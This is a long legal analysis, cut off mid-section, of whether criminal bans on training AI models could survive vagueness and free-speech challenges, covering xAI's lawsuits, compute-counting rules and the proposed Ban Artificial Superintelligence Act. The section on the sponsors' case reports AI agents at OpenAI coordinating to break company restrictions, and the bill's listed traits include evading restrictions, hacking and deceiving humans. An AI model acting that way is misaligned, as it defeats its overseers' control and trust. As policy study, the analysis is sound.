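These decisions would protect an engineer who publishes training software or a paper about a training method somewhat more than they would protect the training run. A person can read source code and learn from it, but hardly anyone reads a list of several hundred billion weights. The run that produces those weights is a computer carrying out instructions, which *Corley* allowed the government to regulate.

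*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) might help developers more. Vermont restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records that showed which drugs individual doctors prescribed, mainly to stop drug companies from using them in marketing. The state argued that the records were a commodity, but the Supreme Court struck down the law, remarking that creating and spreading information is speech. A model learns from information and produces more of it, so a limit on training could look like a limit on that speech. But Vermont's law singled out particular speakers, the marketers, and a particular message. The Court also repeated that the First Amendment does not stop governments from regulating commerce or conduct merely because doing so incidentally burdens speech.

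That last principle is the basis of the government's best reply, that training is a kind of manufacture. A chemical engineer makes hundreds of judgments in designing a plant, and may express some personality in them, but a law against making nerve gas is not a law about speech. A compute threshold applies whether a model's output praises the government or criticizes it. xAI also relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated large websites' choices about which posts to display as expressive. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who agreed with the result, wondered whether those choices would still be expressive if a website's owners left them to an AI system.

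The manufacturing argument has limits too, because restricting the manufacture of tools for speech, such as printing presses, can burden speech. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although paper and ink express nothing. A developer could argue that computing is to a language model what ink is to a newspaper. The analogy seems strained for a law aimed at models that can design pathogens, since that law's purpose is unrelated to what anyone wants to publish. It is stronger for a law that forbids training on certain texts or requires models to take approved positions.

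How strictly a court would judge the law probably depends on how the law defines prohibited training. A court would probably treat a prohibition based on computing or on a physical danger as regulation of conduct with some side effects on speech, and a prohibition based on what a model may express as regulation of speech.

### What the answer would change

If training is speech, the law has to be more precise, and developers could argue overbreadth on behalf of researchers who are not in court. They could separately claim that the law violates the First Amendment however clear it is. Under *Junger* and *Corley*, a law aimed at what code does would face intermediate scrutiny on that claim, so the government would have to show an important interest and a reasonably close fit between the law and its aim.

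If training is only conduct, those advantages mostly disappear. Whether training counts as speech would matter moderately for a criminal ban, which would have to meet the stricter standard for criminal laws either way. It would matter a great deal for a civil reporting law, which might otherwise get the most lenient test. This may help explain why the recent lawsuits over AI laws, which mostly concern civil duties, rely so heavily on speech arguments.

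### The first vagueness claims against AI laws

xAI has brought the two most relevant cases. California's AB 2013, a statute in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used, and lists 12 topics that the summary must include. xAI asked a federal court to block the law while its lawsuit continued, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, quotes his reasoning at length.

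xAI attacked "high-level summary", along with "dataset" and "data point", which the statute does not define. Bernal thought the list of topics made up for any uncertainty in the first phrase. As for "dataset", he noted that the company used the word with ease throughout its own complaint and had not alleged that it was ambiguous in the industry. This is much the same answer that Flipside got about roach clips.

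The company also objected that the list was open-ended, so a developer could never be sure it had disclosed enough. Bernal replied that a law can be clear enough without a list, and that an incomplete list was therefore probably sufficient. A drafter should be careful about copying this technique into a criminal statute, because the clause that failed in *Johnson* was also a catch-all after a list of examples.

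One of xAI's arguments bears directly on a training ban. Some parts of AB 2013 refer to data used in "training" a system and others to data used in its "development", and xAI argued that it could not tell whether the two terms meant the same thing. Bernal did not resolve this and wanted evidence about the legislature's intent and how the industry uses the terms. He also declined to decide whether the law covers systems that a developer licenses from someone else, because xAI had brought an as-applied challenge and had not alleged that it had any such systems.

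On free speech, Bernal found that the required summaries were probably commercial speech, which gets less protection, and saw no sign that California was trying to influence models' output. He thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning under the intermediate test but had not shown that it was likely to. These findings did not settle whether training itself is speech.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18. One judge asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The court had published no decision by November 28. Meanwhile the district court case is on hold and the disclosure duty remains in force.

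xAI's Colorado lawsuit, filed in April 2026, attacked a wider range of words. The state's AI Act of 2024 required developers of "high-risk" systems to use "reasonable care" to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", with penalties of $20,000 per violation. The act made an exception for efforts to increase diversity or redress "historical discrimination", and xAI asked how far back in history a developer had to look. That is a fair question. The objection to "reasonable care" is much weaker, because courts have applied that phrase in accident cases for a very long time.

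The complaint also shows a difficulty for almost anyone who challenges a training ban before it takes effect. To have the right to sue, xAI had to show that the act arguably applied to it, and it went further by stating that Grok was a high-risk system under the statute's definition. It later argued that the same definition was too vague because it covered virtually every use of AI, which sounds more like a complaint that the law is too broad. A judge could reject the vagueness claim for the reason given in *Humanitarian Law Project*, since by xAI's own account the act clearly covered Grok.

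xAI further objected that Colorado's attorney general had the power both to write rules explaining the act and to decide whom to sue. In *Hoffman Estates* the Court regarded the prospect of clarifying rules as a point in the village's favour. The company's worry is easier to understand if the rules arrive late or the official can change them at will.

No judge appears to have ruled on any of these arguments, and the questions about "historical discrimination" may never get an answer. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. In late April, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the request of all the parties, who expected the legislature to change the law (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*). On May 14, the legislature repealed the act and passed a replacement that takes effect in January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act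 Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). In early October, the lawsuit was still open, enforcement was still suspended, and the attorney general was due to hold a hearing on rules for the new act (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026).

In a third suit, xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on software that makes realistic nude images of people. AI Challenge Watch's page on the case, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, lists only free-speech claims. On September 4, a judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. The company appealed.

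*NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026) is the clearest recent win for a vagueness claim against a technology law. In that case, the Ninth Circuit kept two provisions of California's children's online design law blocked because they did not clearly define the forbidden conduct. One restricted how websites could use a child's personal information, and the other barred manipulative designs known as dark patterns. Both depended partly on whether something was "materially detrimental" to a child's health or well-being. The law was civil, its targets included some of the richest companies in the world, and it applied only if a company knew or had reason to know of the harm. All of these features should have helped the state on the *Hoffman Estates* scale. A ban on training models that would be "materially detrimental" to public safety would use similar wording but carry prison terms, which weigh in favor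 of stricter review.

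## Does a compute threshold give fair notice?

A ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP would not need phrases like "materially detrimental". A developer could check whether a planned run was legal by multiplying a few numbers, and a prosecutor would have to use the same numbers. This works well for most runs, but near the threshold the answer can depend on which computation counts toward the total, and most of the American texts do not fully specify this.

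### Estimating a run before it starts

Engineers usually estimate the computing needed to train a language model with the approximation C = 6ND. C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights. The developer chooses N and D when it designs the model, so it knows both before training starts.

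Suppose a company plans a model with 300 billion parameters (3 × 10^11) and 40 trillion training tokens (4 × 10^13). Pretraining will take 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Reinforcement learning will add 2 × 10^25, for a total of 9.2 × 10^25. The company also plans to use an older model to generate practice problems and solutions for training the new one. Generating this synthetic data will take another 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Whether the run is legal depends on whether that compute counts, because including it raises the total to 1.07 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

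The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) recommend the same formula for some large "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. For those models, N must count only the parameters used per token, or the estimate may be several times too high. A statute is therefore safer if it states the threshold in operations and leaves the formula to guidance.

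The guidelines describe a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, peaks at about 989 trillion operations a second. If 30,000 of them ran at 40% of peak for 70 days, they would perform about 7.2 × 10^25 operations, the same as the pretraining run in the example. The two methods use different records, so an auditor can check one against the other.

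Companies have to reserve chips long before a large training run, and the EU's AI Act relies on this. The Commission expects a developer to estimate its total training compute before the main pretraining run. If the estimate is over the threshold, the Commission expects to be notified within two weeks. Otherwise, it expects the developer to keep monitoring the total.

An estimate made in advance is still rough. The Commission accepts any method the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. For a planned total of 9.2 × 10^25, that margin is almost 2.8 × 10^25, nearly twice the compute for the disputed synthetic data. To be confident of staying under 10^26, a company relying on such an estimate would have to plan for no more than about 7.7 × 10^25. But it can also count compute during the run and stop before reaching the threshold. A developer worried about a forbidden capability has no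 equally dependable way to tell when to stop.

### What counts towards the total

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, reports that no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute. Published estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run, which would put the example at 7.2 × 10^25. Lawmakers therefore have to write their own counting rule.

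President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained the first compute threshold to take effect. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The order did not say how to count operations or who should estimate them, so in practice the reporting company had to make the estimate. The Commerce Department could adjust the threshold, as Inside Global Tech notes. President Trump revoked the order when he took office.

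LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists 12 versions of California's SB 1047 between February and September 2024. According to a California Senate committee's analysis, an early version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could "reasonably be expected to have similar performance capabilities" on common benchmarks. A developer using less compute would have had to predict its own model's scores and compare them with those of a hypothetical 10^26 model. Kentucky's price law had much the same fault because it relied on prices in an imaginary market.

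The legislature dropped the benchmark clause before it passed the bill. The final text of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have set the operation counts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

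Under SB 1047, the developer would have calculated the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". At half its peak speed, an H100 would need about 56 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, so a run of that size would cost $100 million at an average price of about $1.78 an hour. An average market price is a little like the "current rate" of wages in *Connally*, but SB 1047 specified an average and a date. It also let the developer assess the cost, so a court would only have had to decide whether the assessment was reasonable. The bill did not specify who should estimate the number of operations.

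SB 1047 also shows that exact numbers do not guarantee a clear rule. Most duties extended to "covered model derivatives", which included copies fine-tuned with fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations. But as worded, the clause also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million. Read literally, and presumably against the drafters' intent, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 was neither a covered model nor a derivative, although an untouched copy was a derivative.

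California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, has no cost test. Its compute total covers the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but the text does not mention synthetic data. The company in the example could argue that writing practice problems is preparation for training. The state could reply that "shall include" doesn't rule out items beyond those listed. Both readings are reasonable. SB 53 also leaves open who estimates the total, although developers have to estimate it to know whether the law covers them.

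New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set a threshold that combined 10^26 operations with a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from those models using more than $5 million of computing. An amendment in March 2026 changed the act to follow California's template, which Illinois also followed in SB 315. Developers in New York and Illinois probably face the same question about synthetic data, and they too have to make their own estimates.

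Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan borrowed California's formula for their discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft uses the same list but ends it with any "other substantial modification", and it also does not specify who makes the estimate. It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a frontier model, such as adding a feature or releasing the model's weights, which uses no training compute. The definition is also circular. It applies only to frontier models, so a developer would have to know whether a model exceeded the compute threshold before deciding whether a modification counted towards that threshold. A defence lawyer could use this circularity to challenge a criminal ban that relied on the definition.

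The European Commission has the most detailed rules for counting training compute, which apply to the AI Act's rebuttable presumption of systemic risk starting at 10^25 FLOP. In general, all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities counts. This includes the computing used to generate synthetic data that the public cannot access, even data the developer discards. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the computing for all 100. Testing does not count, and neither do failed experiments or the training of separate "reward models" that score answers during reinforcement learning.

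Computing used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data does not count either, because such data may be indistinguishable from the rest of the public internet. This exclusion helps with notice, since a company that collects text from the web cannot know how much computing others used to produce it. Read literally, the exclusion also lets the company in the example reduce its total from 1.07 × 10^26 to 9.2 × 10^25 by publishing its practice problems.

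The developer estimates the training compute and must document the assumptions behind the estimate. The European Commission concedes that it cannot list everything that should count, and its guidelines do not bind developers. The guidelines would still be a much better starting point for a criminal statute than any of the American texts.

### A draft treaty that bans large training runs

The American and European measures attach duties to their thresholds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, has published a draft treaty that uses thresholds to ban training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition under the United States and China, with three limits:

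- Training runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal.
- For models that already exist, further training above 10^23 FLOP is illegal.
- Other runs above 10^22 FLOP need advance approval, and smaller ones are free of oversight.

The first limit, 10^24 operations, is a hundredth of California's threshold. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, whereas operations are fairly easy to define and measure. They chose this limit because they expect models trained with fewer operations to be safe with current algorithms, and because it leaves some room for algorithms to improve. It is a third of the 3 × 10^24 operations they give for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art when they wrote.

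The draft sets a lower threshold for existing models because the weights of many large ones are already public. Governments can't recall those weights, but they can try to stop anyone from making large changes to them. The lowest threshold is meant to spare hobbyists. By the draft's estimate, a run of 10^22 FLOP would take about a week on 16 H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000, so few people would cross that threshold by accident.

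The draft treaty also defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No developer could test a model against that definition, and the draft does not require them to. It assumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. An American prosecutor probably could not use such an assumption to prove a defendant's intent, but a statute could make exceeding the limit the offence. Congress would need to pass a statute to carry out the treaty in any case, as it did for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

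The draft treaty clearly requires permission for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but it is much less clear about which runs will be approved. The developer's government must submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run. They check that the developer uses only techniques on an approved list, but the draft doesn't say this is the only ground for refusal. If Congress copied this into a criminal law, a developer could object, as Edward Lawson did in *Kolender*, that legality depended on whether an official was satisfied.

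### Modified, merged and distilled models

Under a cumulative counting rule, a model can cross the threshold long after its developer has finished the main training run. Suppose the company in the example leaves out the synthetic data and finishes at 9.2 × 10^25, then updates the model every month with another 2 × 10^24 of training. The fifth update brings the total past 10^26. If training past that threshold were banned, this routine update would be a crime, although a company that kept a running total would know in advance that it was about to cross the threshold.

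A company that modifies someone else's model has a harder time knowing whether the model crosses the threshold, because the original developer may keep its total training compute secret. SB 53 largely avoids this problem because it counts a person as a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold themselves. The Obernolte and Trahan draft leaves out that condition and covers any company with more than $50 million in revenue that "has trained" a frontier model. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model for a week has arguably trained one.

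The European rule is more carefully drafted. A company that modifies another company's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the systemic-risk class. The company can check most of this against its own records.

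Developers can also combine models by averaging their weights, which takes hardly any computing. The Commission adds up the compute used to train all the original models, so merging two models trained with 6 × 10^25 operations each would produce one counted at 1.2 × 10^26. A statute that forbade only "training runs" above 10^26 would not clearly cover the merged model, because each original run was legal and the engineer who averaged the weights arguably didn't train anything. SB 53 might cover merging as a "material modification", but its text refers to modifying "a preceding foundation model", in the singular.

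A developer might also split the work across several runs. The draft treaty applies its limits to each run, and its definitions don't provide for adding successive runs together. Someone could fine-tune an existing model ten times, using 9 × 10^22 FLOP each time, and argue that every run was below 10^23. Drafters who consider this evasion can write a clause against it, but a defendant could fairly say that this text lacks one.

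In distillation, a developer might train a small model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP on answers from a parent model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the parent. It does count the compute used to generate the answers if the data is private, but that is normally a small part of the total. The small model could therefore have much of the parent's ability and still fall well below a 10^26 threshold. The developer would know that the threshold doesn't cover the model, but the public may be no safer.

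New York's original clause on distillation would have covered some of these models, but it could have raised new doubts about what else it covered. The public web now contains a great deal of AI-written text, so a company that trains a model on ordinary web pages is training it partly on larger models' outputs. A statute would have to make clear whether that is distillation.

### Computing after training, and falling needs

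A model can often give better answers if it works on each question for longer, but none of these thresholds counts the computing a model does when it answers users. A developer could therefore train a model just below the threshold and sell a version that works for an hour before it answers. The rule is usually clear, though it does not cover one of the main ways of making a model more capable.

What counts toward the threshold is less clear when the same computing serves both customers and training. A company might save millions of its model's answers to customers and train the next version on the best ones. The Commission's rule about private synthetic data includes discarded samples, so read literally it might cover every answer the company considered and rejected. The company would presumably say that it generated those answers to serve customers. A criminal law would need to settle this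 point, which a drafter could do in one sentence.

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, because algorithms and data improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the requirement falls by a factor of three a year. At that rate, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP now would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and would fall below the draft treaty's 10^24 limit in a little over four. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research on a slightly slower trend, in which better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues quote an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold.

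If better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to train dangerous models, a fixed threshold will cover a smaller share of those models over time, though its wording will give developers as much notice as it did on the first day. The draft treaty would therefore restrict research on algorithms as well as training. A government could instead lower the threshold regularly, perhaps through an agency.

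### How many models are over the line?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size of AI models, lists 33 models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It could not rule out another 22 because they were too close to that threshold or too poorly documented. The list seems to stop around mid-2025, so the number is certainly higher now. The group describes xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP.

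Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Its middle projection for 2030 is over 200. These figures do not count fine-tuned versions of a model separately. A separate forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), projects 45 to 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10^25.

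Growth on this scale would weaken one of the government's arguments for a lenient vagueness test, that the law applies only to a few rich companies with good lawyers. It would also give prosecutors more violators to choose from if the ban went unenforced for a while. Charging one company and sparing another may be unfair, but it would not make the law vague, because the law still supplies a standard.

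Outsiders often can't tell which models are over the threshold. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. When a developer publishes too little, the group may infer the compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by an average factor of 2.2 in its tests. An official without access to the company's logs could not responsibly bring charges over a model near the threshold. But the company has those logs, and fair notice depends on what the person subject to the law can find out.

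### Notice or aim?

The Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Williams* (2008) that a law is vague if people cannot tell what the incriminating fact is, not merely because that fact is sometimes hard to establish. A developer's 30% uncertainty about its own total is a difficulty of establishing the fact, and so is a rival's secrecy about how much computing went into a model. These difficulties could still produce unjust convictions, but a scienter requirement would deal with most of them. If prosecutors had to prove that a developer knew its run would exceed 10^26, a developer whose honest estimate turned out slightly low would not be guilty.

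Most criticisms of compute thresholds, including those based on small distilled models, inference compute and better algorithms, are about whether the thresholds cover the right models. A legislature could ignore these criticisms and still write a law that every developer understood.

The gaps in the counting rules create a fair notice problem. The company in the example can know every fact about its run and still be unable to tell from SB 53 whether the total is 9.2 × 10^25 or 1.07 × 10^26. Merged weights raise the same problem, and it is worse for "substantial modification" in the Obernolte and Trahan draft. A facial challenge would probably still fail, because a run of 10^24 is legal and a run of 10^27 is not under any counting method. But the company would have a decent as-applied challenge if prosecutors charged it over the synthetic data.

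Under a ban, uncertainty about how to count compute would affect more than a few unusual runs. Under a reporting law, few companies have a reason to care whether they finish just above or below the line. Under a ban, the most ambitious developers would all want to train the largest legal model, so their runs would cluster just under the threshold, where the counting rule matters most. Cautious developers would stop at about 7 × 10^25 operations to stay legal under any reading of the rule.

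Legislatures can easily fix these faults by adopting a list like the Commission's and adding a rule for whatever the list leaves out. When a threshold covers the wrong models, it is harder to fix without making the law less clear. The obvious way to catch a small but dangerous model is to cover any model with "similar performance capabilities" to a large one, as the early version of SB 1047 did, but a developer cannot reliably check before training whether a model will meet that standard.

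## Can a forbidden capability be defined clearly enough?

The California legislature removed the clause on "similar performance capabilities" before it passed SB 1047. But the best-known training ban proposed in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, defines most of what it forbids by capability. Sanders and Casar introduced it on September 23, 2026 (S. 5493 in the Senate). Its permanent bans would apply to models based on their abilities, however little computing went into them, so they would cover small distilled models that a compute threshold misses. But developers would have to predict and measure those abilities accurately enough to avoid prison.

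### What S. 5493 forbids

The bill's first ban is on artificial superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines this as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The version that Sanders and Casar had summarised on September 3 was broader. It covered a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed people's across a "broad range" of domains or tasks. According to Stan, the introduced bill requires a system to exceed people's abilities, not just match them, in most domains. The September 3 version also gave "undermining the U.S. government" as an example of disempowering humanity. A chatbot that wrote effective propaganda might arguably undermine the government,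 so the definition is better without that example.

The second ban applies to systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Reason, the bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Any one of the six makes it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy the system, even for use only inside the company that built it.

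Stan reports that the bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. A developer can tell fairly easily whether the pause covers a planned training run, subject to the counting problems that affect any compute threshold. It is harder to tell when the pause ends, because government departments are seldom fully staffed. A company that resumed training after the first rules came out might have to argue in court over whether unfilled posts meant the pause was still in force. Congress could avoid this by ending the pause on the day the department publishes a notice.

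During the pause, a company planning a run above 10^25 would not need to interpret the capability bans, since the run would be illegal anyway. The bans would matter at first to people who train smaller models and anyone who already possesses a model with one of the traits.

### The sponsors' case

The sponsors argue that AI companies are losing control of what they build. Their main example is an incident in July 2026, when more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got access to the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The office also says that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic promised to halt or delay development if their models became too dangerous, but that none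 has taken meaningful steps to act on its promise. Casar told reporters that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments that each company bases on its own tolerance for risk.

Several employees of AI companies support the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks the current path will most likely end in an "existential catastrophe for humanity" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

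These reasons to want a ban don't show that developers could understand this one. Supporters could still argue that the companies' own promises show the ban is clear enough. A company that promises to stop at a dangerous capability presumably believes it can recognise one, and the Supreme Court accepts technical terms that the people subject to a law already understand. I expect the companies to answer that, under their own promises, they chose the tests, judged the results and could revise the policy later, whereas an engineer on trial would have to accept a jury's judgment.

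### Better than which humans?

The word "superintelligence" has no settled ordinary meaning for a court to rely on. Roll Call describes it as a term for theoretical AI beyond even artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would equal human reasoning. President Trump has said he would use it for AI in general, because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Casar described superintelligence as AI that people can no longer control or turn off, in a television interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*. A court would apply the bill's definition, which makes a system that beats people at most tasks illegal even if it shuts down whenever told to.

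That definition leaves out several things a tester would need to know. Suppose an official tests a model in 20 fields, from contract law to programming. The model beats the average adult in 19 of them, the average professional in 12 and the best specialists in six. It is illegal if compared with average adults or professionals, but legal if compared with the best specialists. The result also depends on how the official divides the fields. Suppose programming is one of the six, and the official splits it into ten fields. If the model beats the best specialists in all ten, it now beats them in 15 of 29 fields, which is most, so it is illegal by that comparison too.

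This resembles the problem in *Connally*, where Oklahoma required contractors to pay the current wage, but employers paid a range of wages. More testing would not help the developer in the example, who already knows every score.

People who follow AI closely disagree about where current models stand. On September 3, the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model, Astra. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. In October, Ganglani (2026) wrote in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a blog post on the bill, that no model on the market came close to general superhuman performance. The two statements could both be true, because matching human performance is easier than surpassing it. But the September 3 wording covered models that "match" human performance,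 so prosecutors could have used Brockman's remark as evidence.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, Senator Josh Hawley's earlier bill, uses a narrower definition with three required conditions. The system must be able to work autonomously for long periods in open-ended settings, match or exceed people across most domains or tasks, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. The first condition is fairly easy to observe. The other two raise many of the same questions as S. 5493, but a developer can rule out liability by showing that the system fails any one of the three.

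S. 2938 also has milder consequences. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. It does not make superintelligence a crime. The September 3 summary of the Sanders and Casar bill repeats some of S. 2938's wording almost exactly, including the phrase about easy modification, so the drafters probably borrowed from it. They made superhuman performance sufficient by itself and turned self-modification into a separate precursor trait. Their criminal ban therefore uses a definition written to guide government testers, without two of its three safeguards.

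Lawmakers in the UK are also seeking to ban superintelligent AI, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

### Real models and imagined successors

The clause in *Johnson* was void for vagueness because it required judges to estimate the risk posed by a hypothetical crime. S. 5493 requires judgments about real models in some provisions and about hypothetical events in others.

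The second definition of superintelligence is the hardest to apply to a real model. Nobody can test whether a system is able to destroy humanity, so a jury would have to imagine the attempt and decide what equipment and money the system had, how quickly governments reacted, and whether other AI systems helped those governments. Expert witnesses would have no past cases to draw on. The evidence would be better if a model had been caught preparing such an attempt, but the jury would still have to guess whether the plan could have worked.

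The precursor traits look more concrete, because a system has to display one. Whether they are concrete enough depends on how a court reads "could lead to". If the six traits are the complete list, the phrase only explains why Congress chose them, and the jury can ignore it. If they are examples, the ban also covers any other characteristic that could lead to superintelligence, and almost any advance in machine learning might, including better memory for long documents or a cheaper way to train. The jury would then have to imagine how AI research will develop and decide how probable superintelligence had to be, since "could" sets no minimum. In *Johnson*, the Court held a clause void for vagueness because it combined these two uncertainties, even though its phrase, "serious potential risk", was arguably more demanding than "could lead to".

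A court would probably read the list as complete, since judges look for a reading that makes a federal law clear. The drafters could remove the doubt by deleting the phrase.

Even if the list is complete, its traits vary considerably in clarity. A tester can direct a model to break into a computer network and see whether it succeeds. For weapons "uplift", a tester might compare people using the model with people using only a search engine, but the result would depend on whether the participants were novices or trained chemists, and on how much improvement counted as uplift. The capacity to deceive humans is the least clear trait, because read literally it covers a model that can bluff at poker. The drafters presumably meant a model that misleads its developers or users in pursuit of goals they did not give it, and should have specified that.

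Reason also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This is a serious policy objection, but it has little to do with vagueness. Legislatures often ban the possession of dangerous things before anyone gets hurt. A law against owning a live hand grenade is clear because the owner can identify a grenade without predicting what harm it might cause.

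### Guilt that depends on the finished model

Suppose a company trains a programming model to find and repair software faults, using 8 × 10^24 operations, a little below the limit for the pause. Tests after training show that the model can also exploit those faults to break into other people's computers. If the law forbids systems with hacking ability, the company has already developed one and now possesses it.

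The Supreme Court dealt with similar uncertainty in *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979). Pennsylvania required doctors performing abortions to try to save the fetus if it was viable, meaning able to survive outside the womb, or if there was "sufficient reason to believe" that it "may be viable". Doctors who didn't try could face criminal charges. The Court found it unclear whether "may be viable" meant something different from "viable", and whether the test was the doctor's own judgment or that of other experts. Doctors had to estimate the chance of survival from several imprecise facts, such as the length of the pregnancy and the weight of the fetus. Even doctors who agreed on the chance disagreed about how high it had to be to call the fetus viable.

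Pennsylvania's law did not clearly require a guilty state of mind, so a doctor could be liable for an honest mistake. The Court called the law "little more than a trap for those who act in good faith" and held it void. The Court has since overruled the decisions recognizing a right to abortion, but its reasoning about vagueness does not depend on that right.

In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), the case about anatomical landmarks, the Court upheld the federal statute partly because it required intent. Doctors argued that they could not predict how a procedure would go and might pass a landmark by accident. The Court replied that the statute applied only to a doctor who intended from the start to deliver the fetus to the landmark and then perform a separate act to kill it. A doctor who passed the landmark by accident committed no crime, so doctors did not have to predict how a procedure would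 go to avoid breaking the law.

Recklessness, the standard in S. 5493, falls between these cases. The programming company would not be liable if the hacking ability was a complete surprise. If its engineers had forecast a 10% chance of it before training, a jury would have to decide whether 10% was a substantial risk and whether the model's benefits justified taking it. Juries make comparable judgments about dangerous driving, so this alone would probably not make the law vague. But the jury would first have to decide what counts as the forbidden ability. If that is unclear, requiring recklessness about it helps much less than requiring recklessness about a measured fact.

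The standard could also discourage careful testing. Recklessness normally requires awareness of the risk, so a company that estimates the risk at 10% in writing gives prosecutors evidence, while one that never estimates it may be able to plead ignorance. A court could treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but it is difficult to prove that a company avoided a test on purpose. A safe harbour for developers who test at set points and stop training when a result is positive would give them a reason to test.

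Banning possession raises a further problem, because an ability may be discovered long after training. Someone who downloaded an open model last year may learn tomorrow that another user has found a way to make it hack. Under the September 3 summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. That is sensible, but somebody has to hold the model while engineers remove them. A criminal ban on possession therefore needs an exception for that period and a deadline for reporting the discovery.

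### How much a test result can change

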